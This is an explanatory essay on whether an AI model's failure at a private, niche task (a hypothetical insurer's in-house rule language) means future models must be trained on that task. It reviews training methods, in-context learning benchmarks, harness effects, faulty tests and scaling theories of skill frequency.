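# Does an AI model's failure on a niche private task mean that future models must be trained on it?

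## The argument and the background it needs

A large language model is a computer program that produces text and code and, with the right software around it, can do office work such as editing a spreadsheet. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training. Companies that try a leading model on their own work often find a narrow task it fails at. Many of these tasks are niche, meaning that few people do them and general training data contains little or nothing like them. Many are also private, or proprietary, because the data, tools or standards of success belong to one organisation that does not publish them.

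Some people infer from such failures that future models will keep failing until a developer trains one on the task itself. Others expect models to become able to do the task as they improve generally, without anyone targeting it. Which side is right matters to a company that has to choose between sharing its data with a developer and waiting a year, and the answer depends a good deal on what each side is claiming.

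### How a model gets its abilities

Developers train a model in stages, starting with pretraining on an enormous collection of text, much of it from the public web. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), then an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the right token more likely. Dario Amodei, who runs the developer Anthropic, puts the quantity of text at trillions of tokens in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He also stresses the need for variety in the text. OpenAI trained GPT-1, an early model, on a narrow body of literary text, and it did poorly on other kinds. Generalisation, meaning success on material unlike the training examples, appeared when OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a broad scrape of the web.

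Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. Its simplest form is fine-tuning, in which a developer or customer trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. The other main form is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model practises on tasks and a grader scores the results. According to heise online's summary, *AI Safety Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 attributes a growing share of recent gains to post-training. Kourabi and Patel (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, go further and claim that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one pretrained model, GPT-4o. Pretraining still matters, though, and OpenAI's announcement of a later flagship, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits work on both pretraining and post-training.

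Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the trade for the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, describe how the practice works. An RL environment is a simulated workplace or problem set, such as a copy of Excel or of a Bloomberg terminal, together with the actions the model may take there. Each task has an instruction (make a pivot table of revenue by region) and a grader, usually automatic, that checks the result. The model tries the task many times, the grader scores each try, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to favour the strategies that scored well. If every try fails, all the scores are the same and the algorithm has no basis for favouring one strategy over another. Several interviewees therefore wanted tasks on which the model already succeeds 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 tries.

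All of this changes the weights, unlike in-context learning, where the user puts instructions, a manual or a few solved examples into the prompt. The model works from them for as long as they stay there. The next session starts without them unless somebody supplies them again.

### The insurer's rules, and four premises

A hypothetical insurer writes its rules for paying, reducing or refusing claims in a programming language that its own staff designed. It has a 40-page manual for the language and 300 past cases, each with a request in plain English and the code that the staff approved. None of this has ever left the company. The insurer tests a leading model on 50 new requests, and the model's code passes on 6.

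Somebody at the insurer now argues that there is no point in waiting for next year's model. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The failure shows that the model lacks an ability.
2. The model lacks the ability because its training held too little of the task.
3. Training on other tasks will not supply the ability.
4. The task's data will stay out of general training, that is, out of the training that developers give the models they sell to everyone.

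If all four hold, next year's model fails too, and so does the one after it, until the insurer hands over its files.

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Amodei (and a different Patel from the one at SemiAnalysis), sets out much of the thinking behind this in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025). He recalls a dinner at which a biologist said that part of her work was looking at slides and deciding whether a dot is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only resembles one. An AI researcher answered that image classification is a textbook problem and that "we could easily train for that". Patel thought this answer revealed the problem. Each laboratory prepares its slides differently, so somebody would have to build a training pipeline for this laboratory's macrophages and then another for the next small task, whereas a new colleague would learn both from a few corrections.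 He thinks most jobs are full of such tasks.

In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, Andrew Ng, who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, describes developers' work similarly. To make a model good at a particular programming language, or at some niche in healthcare or finance, researchers find or generate a lot of data, then clean, deduplicate and paraphrase it. For tasks such as using a web browser, they build many simulated environments, which takes even more work.

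Both accounts support the premise that thin training data causes the failures, but they give less support to the premise that other training will not help. Developers' use of the laborious method shows that it works, and probably that it was the quickest method at the time, but it doesn't show that other methods would fail. There is a separate dispute about what developers' spending on environments reveals about their expectations. Neither Patel nor Ng holds the argument in its strongest form. Patel expects models that learn on the job as well as people do, perhaps within five to ten years of further progress, and Ng expects piecemeal work plus some limited generalisation to keep progress rapid.

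The premise that the data will stay out of training has two possible grounds. The more obvious one is secrecy. Patel gives the other in a later essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, which argues that nobody can fit into a shared training run all the knowledge of things like how one organisation fits together and what usually goes wrong there. On this view, an insurer might find no developer who wanted its files even if it was happy to give them away.

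### What the rival view denies

The rival view rejects the premise that training on other tasks will not supply the ability. Many who hold it also doubt that the failure shows a missing ability, since a better prompt or better tools might raise the same model's score. They can accept the rest of the argument, and they need not claim that the insurer's language was ever in the training data or ever will be.

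Amodei put the case to Patel by analogy with pretraining. Developers trained models on a great deal of text, without trying to cover every way of putting words together, and the models generalised. He remembered giving a model a list of house prices and floor areas. It continued the pattern, in effect doing a rough linear regression, which it had never seen in that form. He said that RL environments serve the same purpose, and that Anthropic wants breadth from them and is not trying to cover each skill. Amodei has a commercial interest in the claim, and an analogy is weaker evidence than a measurement. In a later essay, Patel describes fairly sympathetically the same bet that training on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments will produce general problem-solving. He calls it an open empirical question whether the generalisation reaches that far.

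Training on other tasks cannot teach a model the keywords of the insurer's language, because nobody outside the company has seen it. The model has to get those facts from the prompt, from tools that let it look them up or test its code, or from training on the insurer's own material. So if next year's general model succeeds, it will be because broad training has made it better at reading a manual and working from it. The premise about other training has to rule out this indirect route too, and people who defend the argument often forget to do so.

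*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models learn from a manual or similar material in the prompt. It used 500 bodies of material that experts had invented, altered or drawn from obscure sources, including the legal system of a fictional country and new programming languages. The prompt contained everything a model needed for the 1,899 tasks, and without that material a model solved under 1% of them. With it, ten leading models of late 2025 solved 17.2% on average. GPT-5.1 did best at 23.7%, while its successor GPT-5.2 solved only 18.1%, so a newer version does not always do better at this. A solution counted only if it met every criterion for its task, and tasks had about 17 criteria on average. Results also varied greatly with the type of material. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks that required applying written legal rules, but most solved fewer than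 15% of those with an invented mathematical formalism. A claims language presumably combines features of both types.

*EsoLang-Bench* reports less encouraging results. Five leading models that scored 85–95% on standard programming tests scored 0–11% on equivalent problems in esoteric languages, which have few examples on the public web. Putting solved examples in the prompt did not help. However, such languages are often deliberately awkward, whereas an insurer's staff will have designed their own language to be usable.

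Surge AI, which sells training data and environments and so has an interest in showing gaps in models' abilities, has tested newer models. Its HANDBOOK.md benchmark places a model in 65 simulated companies, where it must follow a long policy document while working across email, spreadsheets and calendars. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 leads the leaderboard on Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page with 52.3%. Following a policy is easier in some ways than learning a programming language, so this score can't be applied to the insurer's case or read as an improvement on the CL-bench scores. But it is hard to reconcile with the claim that models can do nothing with a company's rules unless a developer has trained them on those rules. An insurer that wanted dependable code would still need someone to check it.

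### Two predictions that people run together

"Models will need training on this" can mean that any model that solves the task will have been trained on it, or that the task will stay unsolved. The first prediction needs only the claims about the missing ability, its cause and the uselessness of other training. The second also needs the premise that the data will stay out of training.

Suppose a developer buys the insurer's 300 cases and builds a training environment from them, and its next model passes 45 of the 50 test requests. The prediction that models would keep failing the task was wrong. The prediction that a solution would come through training on the task was right, or at least not refuted. If instead the developer never sees the files and its next model passes 45 with only the manual in the prompt, both predictions are wrong.

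If the score stays at 6 passes in 50 for three years, the prediction of failure looks good, but the result shows only that general improvement over that time was not enough. It is weak evidence that training on the task was the only way to raise the score. A short plateau should be treated with some suspicion, because scores on a private test at the security company ZeroPath stalled in 2025 but had moved by 2026. Training on the task might not be enough either. A developer could train a model on the 300 cases and see no improvement because the model almost never succeeds, which leaves the grader almost nothing to reward. At 6 passes in 50, the insurer's model probably succeeds often enough to avoid this problem.

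A forecast about "future models" should also specify which models it covers. The insurer could fine-tune a copy of a model for its own use and keep the files in-house. That copy might solve the task while every general model on the market still failed.

### Impossible, later or dearer

The word "need" can have three meanings here, which differ in strength. The strongest is that no model will ever do the task without training on it. A single model that passes the test using only the manual is enough to refute this claim. Few careful people seem to believe it, though many talk as if they do.

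A weaker claim is that success will come later without the training than with it. If training on the 300 cases would get the insurer to 45 passes next spring, and general progress would get it there in three years, the insurer has good reason to seek the training even though the task does not strictly require it. A claim of this kind needs dates, because without them its defender can respond to every failure by saying that success has not come yet.

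Or the model may already be able to do the task, but success is more expensive without training, for example because the model has to reread the manual in every session and make several attempts. Forty pages come to perhaps 25,000 tokens. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* gives a figure of 320 kilobytes of working memory per prompt token for Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, so the manual would take up about 8 gigabytes. Training also costs money. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of writing one RL task at $200 to $2,000, and the company Mechanize estimates about $2,400 of computing per task during training. At those prices, turning all 300 cases into tasks would cost $60,000 to $600,000, and training on them would take about $720,000 of computing. These prices come from large developers' training runs, and fine-tuning a small model would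 need a separate estimate.

Patel addresses the cost argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, granting that it makes sense to train a skill in once when every customer uses it, as with browsers and terminals. The cost looks harder to justify for a language with one customer. So the task that training would help most may be one that no developer finds worth paying for, in which case the insurer would have to pay for the training alone.

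### Training on the task and training on the field

Many disagreements over whether a model "was trained on it" depend on how broadly "it" is defined. Task-specific training changes the model's weights using examples of the task itself or practice on close copies, such as the insurer's 300 cases or new requests written in the same language. Domain training uses other tasks from the same field, such as other insurers' claims rules or other companies' in-house rule languages. General capability gains come from scale, better methods or broad training not aimed at the task or its field.

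Domain training in office work is growing. One founder told Barber and Denain that "enterprise workflows are going to explode this year", and the environments for this training cover tasks such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. Suppose a developer adds 200 rule languages invented by its contractors, and thousands of claims from other insurers, to its next model's training. That model then passes 44 of the 50 requests with the manual in its prompt. One side will attribute the result to the insurance training, while the other will say that the model generalised, because this rule language was not in its training.

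Both descriptions are accurate, but the original argument fails. It held that the model needed training on this task, and training on related tasks was enough. The weaker claim that somebody had to train the model on related tasks still holds, but it has quite different consequences for the insurer. The insurer can keep its files private, but it depends on developers being interested in insurance.

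If training on neighbouring tasks is also unnecessary, the weaker claim is false too. Dou and colleagues suggest training models on documents full of unfamiliar knowledge, so that they have to learn from what is in the prompt. A developer could do that with drone manuals and fictional legal codes, without any insurance material, and any improvement on the insurer's test would then count as a general gain. Training material is harder to classify when it falls between a close copy of the task and a neighbouring task. A practice language that a contractor wrote after reading the insurer's manual is a close copy. One that happens to share half its syntax with the insurer's language is probably domain training, but people could dispute that.

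## What a failure on a private task can mean

A model can fail a private task even if it has the ability to do it, but the argument starts by treating failure as proof that the ability is missing. When the insurer's model fails 44 of 50 requests, the score depends on the model, but also on what an employee pasted into the prompt, the software around the model, the number of attempts and how somebody marked the results. A fault in any of these other factors can produce a failure, and most such faults cost less to fix than a model's weights.

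In *Useful Outsourcing Is Hard*, the essayist Gwern Branwen suggests a quick way to separate some of these causes, which is to imagine giving the job to an able person who works for free but has amnesia and can communicate only by email. This person would know nothing about the firm except what was in the email. If they couldn't do the job either, the difference between human and artificial intelligence can't explain the model's failure. The insurer could run this test by emailing a freelance programmer exactly what its employee pasted into the prompt. If the email left out the manual, the freelancer would presumably fail nearly every request.

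Gwern applies the comparison to his own work. He asked several 2024 models for feedback on his short essay about why cats bite people who are petting them, and put their contribution at under 5% of the essay's value. He still thought two of them could probably have written it if he had reorganised his whole way of working so that a model could search his clippings, write in his style and edit his website's files. Some of his remedies involve fine-tuning a model on his past writing, so the comparison can show that a model is intelligent enough for a job without settling whether it has to be trained on private material. The comparison is also less useful when the freelancer succeeds and the model fails. The freelancer may be drawing on twenty years of learning new programming languages, and the comparison doesn't show what kind of training would give a model the same skill.

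### Missing facts

A model can fail a private task because it lacks facts such as the column names in a company's private database or the keywords of the insurer's language. To check for this cause, the tester puts those facts in the prompt and reruns the test without changing the model's weights.

*BEAVER* (Chen, Wenz and colleagues, 2024) is a test built from the private databases of real organisations. A model must turn a question in English into a query in SQL, the standard database language, that returns the same result as the approved query. In the first version, GPT-4o answered no questions correctly when software chose ten tables for it to work from, and 2% when the testers gave it exactly the right tables. Many of its mistakes concerned facts specific to the organisation. When a user wanted buildings from before 1950, it compared the date column with the number 1950, although the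 column held full dates in month-day-year form. It looked for the autumn term under "2024F", while the database had "2024FA".

The current version has 9,128 questions over 812 tables, and Chen and colleagues keep 1,150 of the questions unpublished. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best, at 11.4%, and GPT-5.2 scored 10.8%. These scores don't show progress from 0%, because the questions and the software changed along with the models. *NIFT-SQL* (2026) still gives 10.8% as the state of the art, so the published scores are for models from late 2025 and may well understate what newer ones can do.

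*BEAVER* also includes the check for missing facts. With the best software, the seven models answered an average of 9.5% of questions correctly. The average rose to 18.9% when the testers told them which tables and columns to use and how the tables connect. It rose to 25.9% when the testers added the in-house filter conditions and a breakdown of each question into steps. GPT-5.2 reached 30.1% with all this information. The models scored much lower without these facts, but most of their answers were still wrong with them.

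Large databases don't fit in a prompt, so someone has to decide which facts to supply. *Schema-Free Text-to-SQL* (2026) reports that supplying a map of the connections between tables raised the share of queries that ran from 60.8% to 95.7% on 209 *BEAVER* questions. But a query can run and still return the wrong answer. When an AI judge compared the answers, it preferred the new method on 45.5% of questions and the older one on 34.0%. *Beyond the Harness* (2026) tested a company's past queries against short reference cards distilled from them on 300 questions, and the two tied. Giving the model both scored highest, but the sample was too small to conclude much from the difference.

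The insurer's 40-page manual is short enough to give to a model in full. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) describes MTOB, the best-known early test of learning from a book. Models received a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. The testers scored translations from 0 to 100 by how closely their letter sequences matched a reference translation. The best models scored 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang, while a person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in the whole book at once, translated into Kalamang about as well as that person.

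*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) later found that almost all of the benefit came from the book's translated example sentences rather than its explanations of grammar. If the same holds for programming languages, the insurer's 300 past cases may help more in the prompt than its manual.

CL-bench is a harder and more recent test of the same ability. Ten leading models of late 2025 averaged 17.2% on it with all the necessary material in the prompt. The length of the material doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, since it averages about 10,400 tokens, less than half the insurer's manual. About half the tasks build on the answers to earlier ones, which makes them harder. Models did worst, averaging 11.8%, on tasks where they had to work out a law from experimental data or reason inside a simulated environment.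 Dou and colleagues found that many failures came from models ignoring what was in the prompt.

*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) confirms that the material was sufficient. It traces 95.5% of the requirements it examined to the task or the supplied text, which stated 71.6% of them outright. Twelve methods for helping models use the text better brought only limited gains over pasting it in. Missing facts therefore can't explain most of the low CL-bench scores. The models were poor at working from unfamiliar documents, a weakness that isn't specific to any particular company.

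### Standards that nobody wrote down

Sometimes the model has the facts but fails because the people judging its work want something they haven't told it. The insurer's reviewers might reject any code that checks the amount of a loss before the date, because they have always checked the date first, even though this rule isn't in the manual.

*GDPevo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such rules can matter, using 240 office tasks written by AI agents (models working with tools). The tasks were divided into 24 groups, each with its own invented company rules, such as when an invoice expires or which sponsors take priority. Half the tasks were for practice and half were for the test. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, averaged between 43.6% and 50.6% on the test tasks without being told the rules. With no change to their weights, they gained between 5.2 and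 16.4 points after studying five solved practice tasks from the same group and writing notes for themselves. A model that received all the rules along with the solved practice tasks scored 91.6%, again with no change to its weights.

The size of the gap partly reflects how Zhou and colleagues chose the tasks. They kept only groups of tasks on which a trial agent scored roughly 40–60% without practice and gained about 10–30 points with it. We therefore can't infer from the experiment how common unstated rules are in real offices. It does show that a model can look mediocre at a job mainly because nobody has told it the rules.

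The rules for real work can be much harder to write down. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a staff member's attempt to have Claude Opus 4.5 write one of the institute's newsletter articles. The model received the data and access to earlier articles, then about forty comments over two rounds. The draft still had so many small faults that the staff member preferred to start again. Some were factual errors or misplaced text in graphs, which a description of house style would not have prevented. But the staff member also blamed the model's limited knowledge of their writing preferences.

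A company can look for this cause by having two experienced employees mark the same answers separately. If they disagree, there is no settled standard for the model to meet. If they agree, they can write down why they rejected each answer, add those reasons to the prompt and rerun the test. This won't always work, because an expert can't always explain her judgement. Patel's biologist might recognise a macrophage at once but be unable to put all her reasons into words, so examples would have to convey the standard. In *GDPevo*, five examples conveyed only part of the standard. A task that needs thousands of examples may be a good candidate for training even if the model has every general skill the task requires.

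### A poor harness or poor elicitation

A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has, through a better harness or a better prompt.

ARC-AGI-3 is a recent example. In this test from the ARC Prize Foundation, a model plays unfamiliar games without instructions, so the model must work out the rules by playing. People can solve all of the games, but the best score for any model at the launch in March 2026 was 0.50%. In September, the foundation published two results on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other.

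The lower score came from the foundation's Standard harness, which gives models from every developer the same neutral set-up. The higher one came from its Provider Adapter harness, which let the model use OpenAI's context-management features. Context management means choosing what to keep, shorten or drop when a session produces more text than a model can usefully work with. This presumably matters a lot in a long game, since a player who loses track of what has already failed will keep trying it.

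The 37-point gap shows that a model can fail at things it is able to do. Anyone who had seen only the 62.7% would have blamed a missing ability for failures that disappeared when the software changed. Most of the rise from 0.50% comes from the newer model rather than the software, since the foundation treats 62.7% as the score to compare with other models. We can't tell from either score how OpenAI trained that model, and practice on similar games, which would count as domain training, could have contributed. The insurer shouldn't expect a better harness to add 37 points, because translating one request into a page of code creates little history to manage. A tool for running the code and seeing the errors might still help a good deal.

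A change of harness can matter just as much in database work. *Spider 2.0*, from XLANG Lab, tests models on business-style databases that often have more than 1,000 columns. On the 547 questions of its Snow version, the open model DeepSeek-V3 scored 8.78% with XLANG Lab's own harness and 38.03% with ReFoRCE, which explores the columns and takes a majority vote among several candidate queries. OpenAI's o1-preview rose from 23.58% to 31.26%, so the change of harness moved DeepSeek-V3 from well behind o1-preview to ahead of it.

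Poor elicitation often results from a lack of time. The Epoch AI staff member spent 30–60 minutes on each of three tasks and acknowledged that more effort could have improved the results. One task was to move an article from Google Docs to the newsletter platform Substack. Claude's browser extension couldn't copy the text properly, while OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text but invented the footnotes. A better connection to Google Docs would probably have solved the copying problem. The invented footnotes look more like a fault in the model, though it might not have invented them if the software had passed it the real ones. To find out, an evaluator can run the same model in a different harness, preferably with help from someone who has used that harness for similar work.

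### Success on some attempts

Most people who try a model on their own work run each task once. If the model solves a task on 30% of attempts, a single run will probably fail. Over eight independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%, while the chance of all eight succeeding is 0.3⁸, or less than one in ten thousand. In practice a model often repeats the same mistake, so attempts aren't fully independent and extra ones help less than this.

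Occasional success is more useful when the company can easily recognise a right answer. If the insurer has a program that checks the code reliably, it can ask for eight versions and keep one that passes. If a claims specialist has to read each version, checking all eight may take longer than writing the code by hand. Unreliability was more alarming for the Epoch AI staff member, because during the Substack task the agent's cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the unfinished article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

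The insurer should check by repeating all 50 requests, including the 6 that passed. The overall success rate is also uncertain because the sample is so small, and 6 passes out of 50 are compatible with a true rate of about 6% to 24%.

A model that succeeds on 30% of attempts has some ability to do the task, so its failures don't support the argument's opening premise. Reinforcement learning on the task might well raise the success rate to 90%, because there are already many successes to reward. But general improvement could also raise the rate, and a record of failures from single attempts doesn't show which would do so sooner.

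### Defective tests

Developers long used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, as a standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had flawed test cases that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. A test might require a particular function name that the problem never mentions. OpenAI has an interest in blaming the test for its models' failures, but Epoch AI also rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

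The 59.4% applies only to the often-failed problems, so it doesn't show that most of the benchmark is defective. But people who predict that future models will need training on a task also point to problems that models keep failing, and defective problems make up a larger share of these as models improve. Suppose that 3 of the insurer's 50 requests have faulty tests that no correct answer can pass. When the model passes 6 requests, those 3 make up about 7% of its failures. If a later model passes 45, they make up 60%, so most of what looks like a lasting gap in its ability is due to faulty tests.

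Database tests have similar problems. For *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) had experts examine two widely used collections. The experts found errors in 52.8% of the questions or reference answers in BIRD Mini-Dev and 62.8% of those in the Snow version of *Spider 2.0*. These errors make both high and low scores hard to interpret. The top entry on the Snow leaderboard has 90.31%, whereas o1-preview solved only 17.1% of the original *Spider 2.0* tasks. It isn't obvious how a system can match 90% of the expected answers if well over half of the items contain errors. Many of the errors may not affect the final result, or the maintainers may have since corrected some. Developers may also have tuned their systems to reproduce the mistakes, since XLANG Lab has published the expected answers so that people can check their own scores.

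Outsiders can inspect a public test, but usually nobody outside the company sees a private one, and a busy employee may have written it in an afternoon. The insurer can check its own test by mixing approved code written by its staff with the model's failed code and asking a specialist to mark all of it without knowing who wrote what. If the specialist accepts code that the test rejected, or rejects code that the staff had approved, the insurer should repair the test before drawing conclusions about the model.

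### A missing skill

A model that still fails after all these checks probably lacks a skill. Of the six causes, only this one directly supports the argument's opening premise. EsoLang-Bench may be such a case, since solved examples in the prompt didn't help models with esoteric programming languages. Fine-tuning on a few examples can provide further evidence. The next step is to find out which skill is missing, because it may have nothing to do with the data being private.

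*BEAVER* separates two causes of failure, lack of in-house knowledge and query complexity, better than most tests do. Models using the best software answered, on average, 32.0% of the questions that needed in-house knowledge but only a simple query, 7.2% of those that needed a complex query but no special in-house knowledge, and 5.4% of those that needed both. Complexity seems to have lowered scores more than the lack of in-house knowledge did. But even the complex questions used private tables with cryptic names, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of complexity.

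The errors that remained after models had received every hint fit this reading fairly well. Chen and colleagues examined 275 of them and classed 46.8% as faults in the structure or analysis of the query. Models grouped the data at the wrong level, used the wrong kind of calculation across rows, or left out the command that produces subtotals. Another 35.2% involved the wrong tables, columns or connections, even though the hints had supplied the right ones. The remaining 18.0% involved wrong or missing filters. The structural faults matter most for the argument because grouping and subtotals are part of ordinary SQL, which public manuals explain at length, so a developer could improve a model's handling of them without seeing any private database.

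*EGREFINE* (2026) found a more severe version of this problem, apparently with much smaller models. The few *BEAVER* questions that any of its methods solved had approved queries of under 400 characters, with at most one connection between tables. The median approved query in the test was 3,312 characters long. For the longest ones, the models produced only about 30 characters, which suggests that they barely attempted the task. This result is evidence that small models struggle with long queries, but it would be a poor basis for predicting what a leading model will fail at next year.

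### Sorting the insurer's failures

The insurer could work through its 44 failures in the order below. All the numbers are invented.

| What the insurer does | Failures it accounts for | Cause |
|---|---:|---|
| Two specialists re-mark the failed code and find some of it correct | 4 | Defective test |
| Staff run the same prompt five times, and some requests pass at least once | 5 | Low reliability |
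| Staff add the manual's appendix of policy codes, which the employee had left out | 13 | Missing facts |
| Reviewers write down two conventions that they had always applied | 6 | Unstated standards |
| An engineer lets the model run its code and correct the errors | 9 | Poor harness |
| None of these steps helps | 7 | Probably a missing skill |

The order in which the engineer adds fixes affects how many passes are attributed to each. A tool that runs the code might have revealed some of the missing policy codes through its error messages, and if the engineer had added it first, any resulting passes would have counted toward the harness. Each new set-up also needs the same five attempts as the old one, or lucky passes will look like improvements. Fixes can also break requests that already passed, so the insurer should keep rerunning those.

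On these numbers, a missing skill accounts for at most 7 of the 44 failures. The insurer can deal with the other 37 using the model it already has, though it will need longer prompts and extra attempts.

The 7 remaining requests might all involve exceptions within exceptions, such as a refund rule that applies unless the customer has moved abroad, except where the policy is more than ten years old. The insurer could ask the model to write the same rules in Python, a common public language. If it fails in Python too, it has trouble with nested rules in general, and developers have plenty of reasons to fix that without the insurer's files. If it fails only in the insurer's language, even with the manual and past cases in the prompt, that is some evidence that the model lacks something specific to this task.

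## How often a skill must appear in training data

If the insurer's seven remaining failures do come from a missing skill, the next step in the argument is that the training data contained too little of the task. Researchers have good evidence that models do better on things that appeared often in their training data, but much of it concerns facts and pictures. It is less clear how far this holds for writing code in an unfamiliar language.

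### Counting facts and pictures

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) found that models did better on a factual question when more training documents mentioned both its subject and its answer. For a question about the capital of Burkina Faso, those would be documents mentioning both Burkina Faso and Ouagadougou. The researchers counted these documents using software that identified which person, place or thing each phrase referred to. *CoLoTa* (2025), a dataset paper that reviews this work, describes the relationship as causal as well as correlational, so the pattern probably isn't only due to obscure questions being harder.

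Larger models remembered rare facts better, but Kandpal and colleagues estimated that 2022 models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with few supporting documents in the training data.

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), by Udandarao and colleagues, did something similar for models that connect pictures with text. They counted how often a concept, such as a bird species or a type of aircraft, appeared in training sets of about 3 million to 400 million captioned images. They then measured how well models recognised the concept in 17 standard picture collections, and also tested image search and image generation. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the count, so steady gains required exponentially more data. If each tenfold increase added 10 points, to use invented numbers, a model that scored 20% on a bird species it had seen in 100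 pictures would need a million pictures of that species to reach 60%.

Both studies are now mostly of historical interest because they tested what a model can do from memory, and a model with a search tool doesn't need to have memorised the capital of Burkina Faso. Kandpal and colleagues had already found that retrieval (fetching relevant documents and putting them in the prompt) made models less dependent on what they had seen in training. But *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a review of the field by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), concludes that scaling has improved average performance while failures on rare and specialised knowledge persist.

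The picture results resemble the results on facts because the name of a bird species is arbitrary. A model that has never seen the name beside a picture or a description cannot work out which bird it belongs to. Writing a program may be different, since a programmer can often use the rules of a language to work out code she has never seen.

### Skills in order of frequency

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a theory that covers skills as well as facts. It aims to explain why a model's average prediction error falls smoothly as developers add data, even though particular abilities can appear suddenly. The theory makes three assumptions, summarized in *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023). The first is that a model's knowledge and skills come in separate pieces, called quanta. The second is that training produces the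 most useful pieces first. The third is that how often the pieces come up follows a power law, so a few are very common and a great many are rare.

If pₖ is the frequency of the kth most common skill, the assumption is that pₖ is proportional to 1/k^(1+a), where a is a positive number that sets how steeply frequency falls. With a = 0.5, the tenth skill comes up about 32 times less often than the first, because 10^1.5 is about 32, and the hundredth comes up 1,000 times less often than the first.

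Suppose a model must see t examples of a skill to learn it. In a training set of D examples, skill k comes up about D × pₖ times, so the model learns it once D reaches t/pₖ. Because pₖ is proportional to 1/k^1.5, the data required grows as k^1.5, and a skill ten times further down the ranking needs about 32 times the data.

The frequencies must add up to 1, so pₖ is about 1/(2.6 × k^1.5). The skill at rank 10,000 therefore appears about once in 2.6 million examples. If t is 1,000, a model needs about 2.6 billion examples of general data to learn that skill, and about 83 billion to learn the skill at rank 100,000. A developer who builds practice examples for either skill needs only 1,000 of them.

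If a developer simply adds general data, ten times as much data extends the list of learned skills by a factor of about 4.6, because the data needed to learn a skill grows as its rank to the power of 1.5. A model that had reached rank 10,000 would now reach rank 46,000. The remaining avoidable error comes from the skills beyond the last learned rank k, whose combined frequency shrinks as 1/k^a. This error therefore falls with the amount of data D as D^(−a/(1+a)), which with a = 0.5 is one over the cube root of the data, so eight times the data halves it. The model learns each skill suddenly, but the gains are so small and numerous that together they produce the smooth curve developers observe.

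The evidence for the theory is suggestive. Michaud and colleagues confirmed its predictions on toy datasets. They also used a language model's gradients, the signals that tell training how to adjust each weight, to sort its behaviour into skills automatically, and tentatively found that the frequencies of those skills roughly followed a power law of the right steepness. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) later compared the theory with published scaling results and found that it predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how quickly error falls with more training. That paper offers an alternative, the Domino model, in which the time to learn a skill grows in proportion to its rank when the training algorithm adapts the size of its adjustments. A skill ten times further down the ranking then takes ten times as long to learn, rather than 32 times. Its inventors don't claim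 that the Domino model is a full description either. The factor of 32 is best treated as an illustration, since it depends on both a = 0.5 and the theory being right.

A task that has never left one company has a frequency of zero in general training data. Dividing t by zero gives no finite answer, so on this theory no amount of general data would teach the task if it is a single piece, learned all at once or not at all. The argument about the insurer depends on writing code in its language being such a piece. If that task instead combines smaller pieces that all appear elsewhere, the frequency that matters is that of the rarest piece, which could be quite common. The theory doesn't settle which is the case, so the question needs experiments.

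### Five awkward languages

Sharma and Chopra built *EsoLang-Bench* to test models on programming languages that they had rarely seen. It uses five esoteric languages, which people invent mostly as puzzles or jokes:

- Brainfuck has eight one-character commands, which move a pointer along a tape of numbers and change them. It has no variables.
- A Befunge-98 program is a two-dimensional grid, and execution can travel across it in four directions.
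- Whitespace ignores every character except spaces, tabs and line breaks.
- Unlambda does everything by applying functions to other functions.
- Shakespeare programs look like plays, in which the dialogue does the arithmetic.

GitHub, the main public site for code, had 684,596 repositories tagged as Python in May 2026. It had 2,028 tagged as Brainfuck, and between 11 and 125 for each of the other four languages. Tags miss a lot of code, but the ratios give a fair idea of how much more public code there is in Python.

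Sharma and Chopra wrote 80 problems in four levels of difficulty, from adding two integers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. A program solved a problem only if it produced exactly the right output on six tests. The best models solved all 80 in Python and in JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, no model solved anything above the easiest level, even though the prompts included full documentation. No model solved any problem in Whitespace. The top score was 11.2% on Befunge-98, by an OpenAI model that could read error messages from the interpreter (the program that runs the code) and revise its code up to five times.

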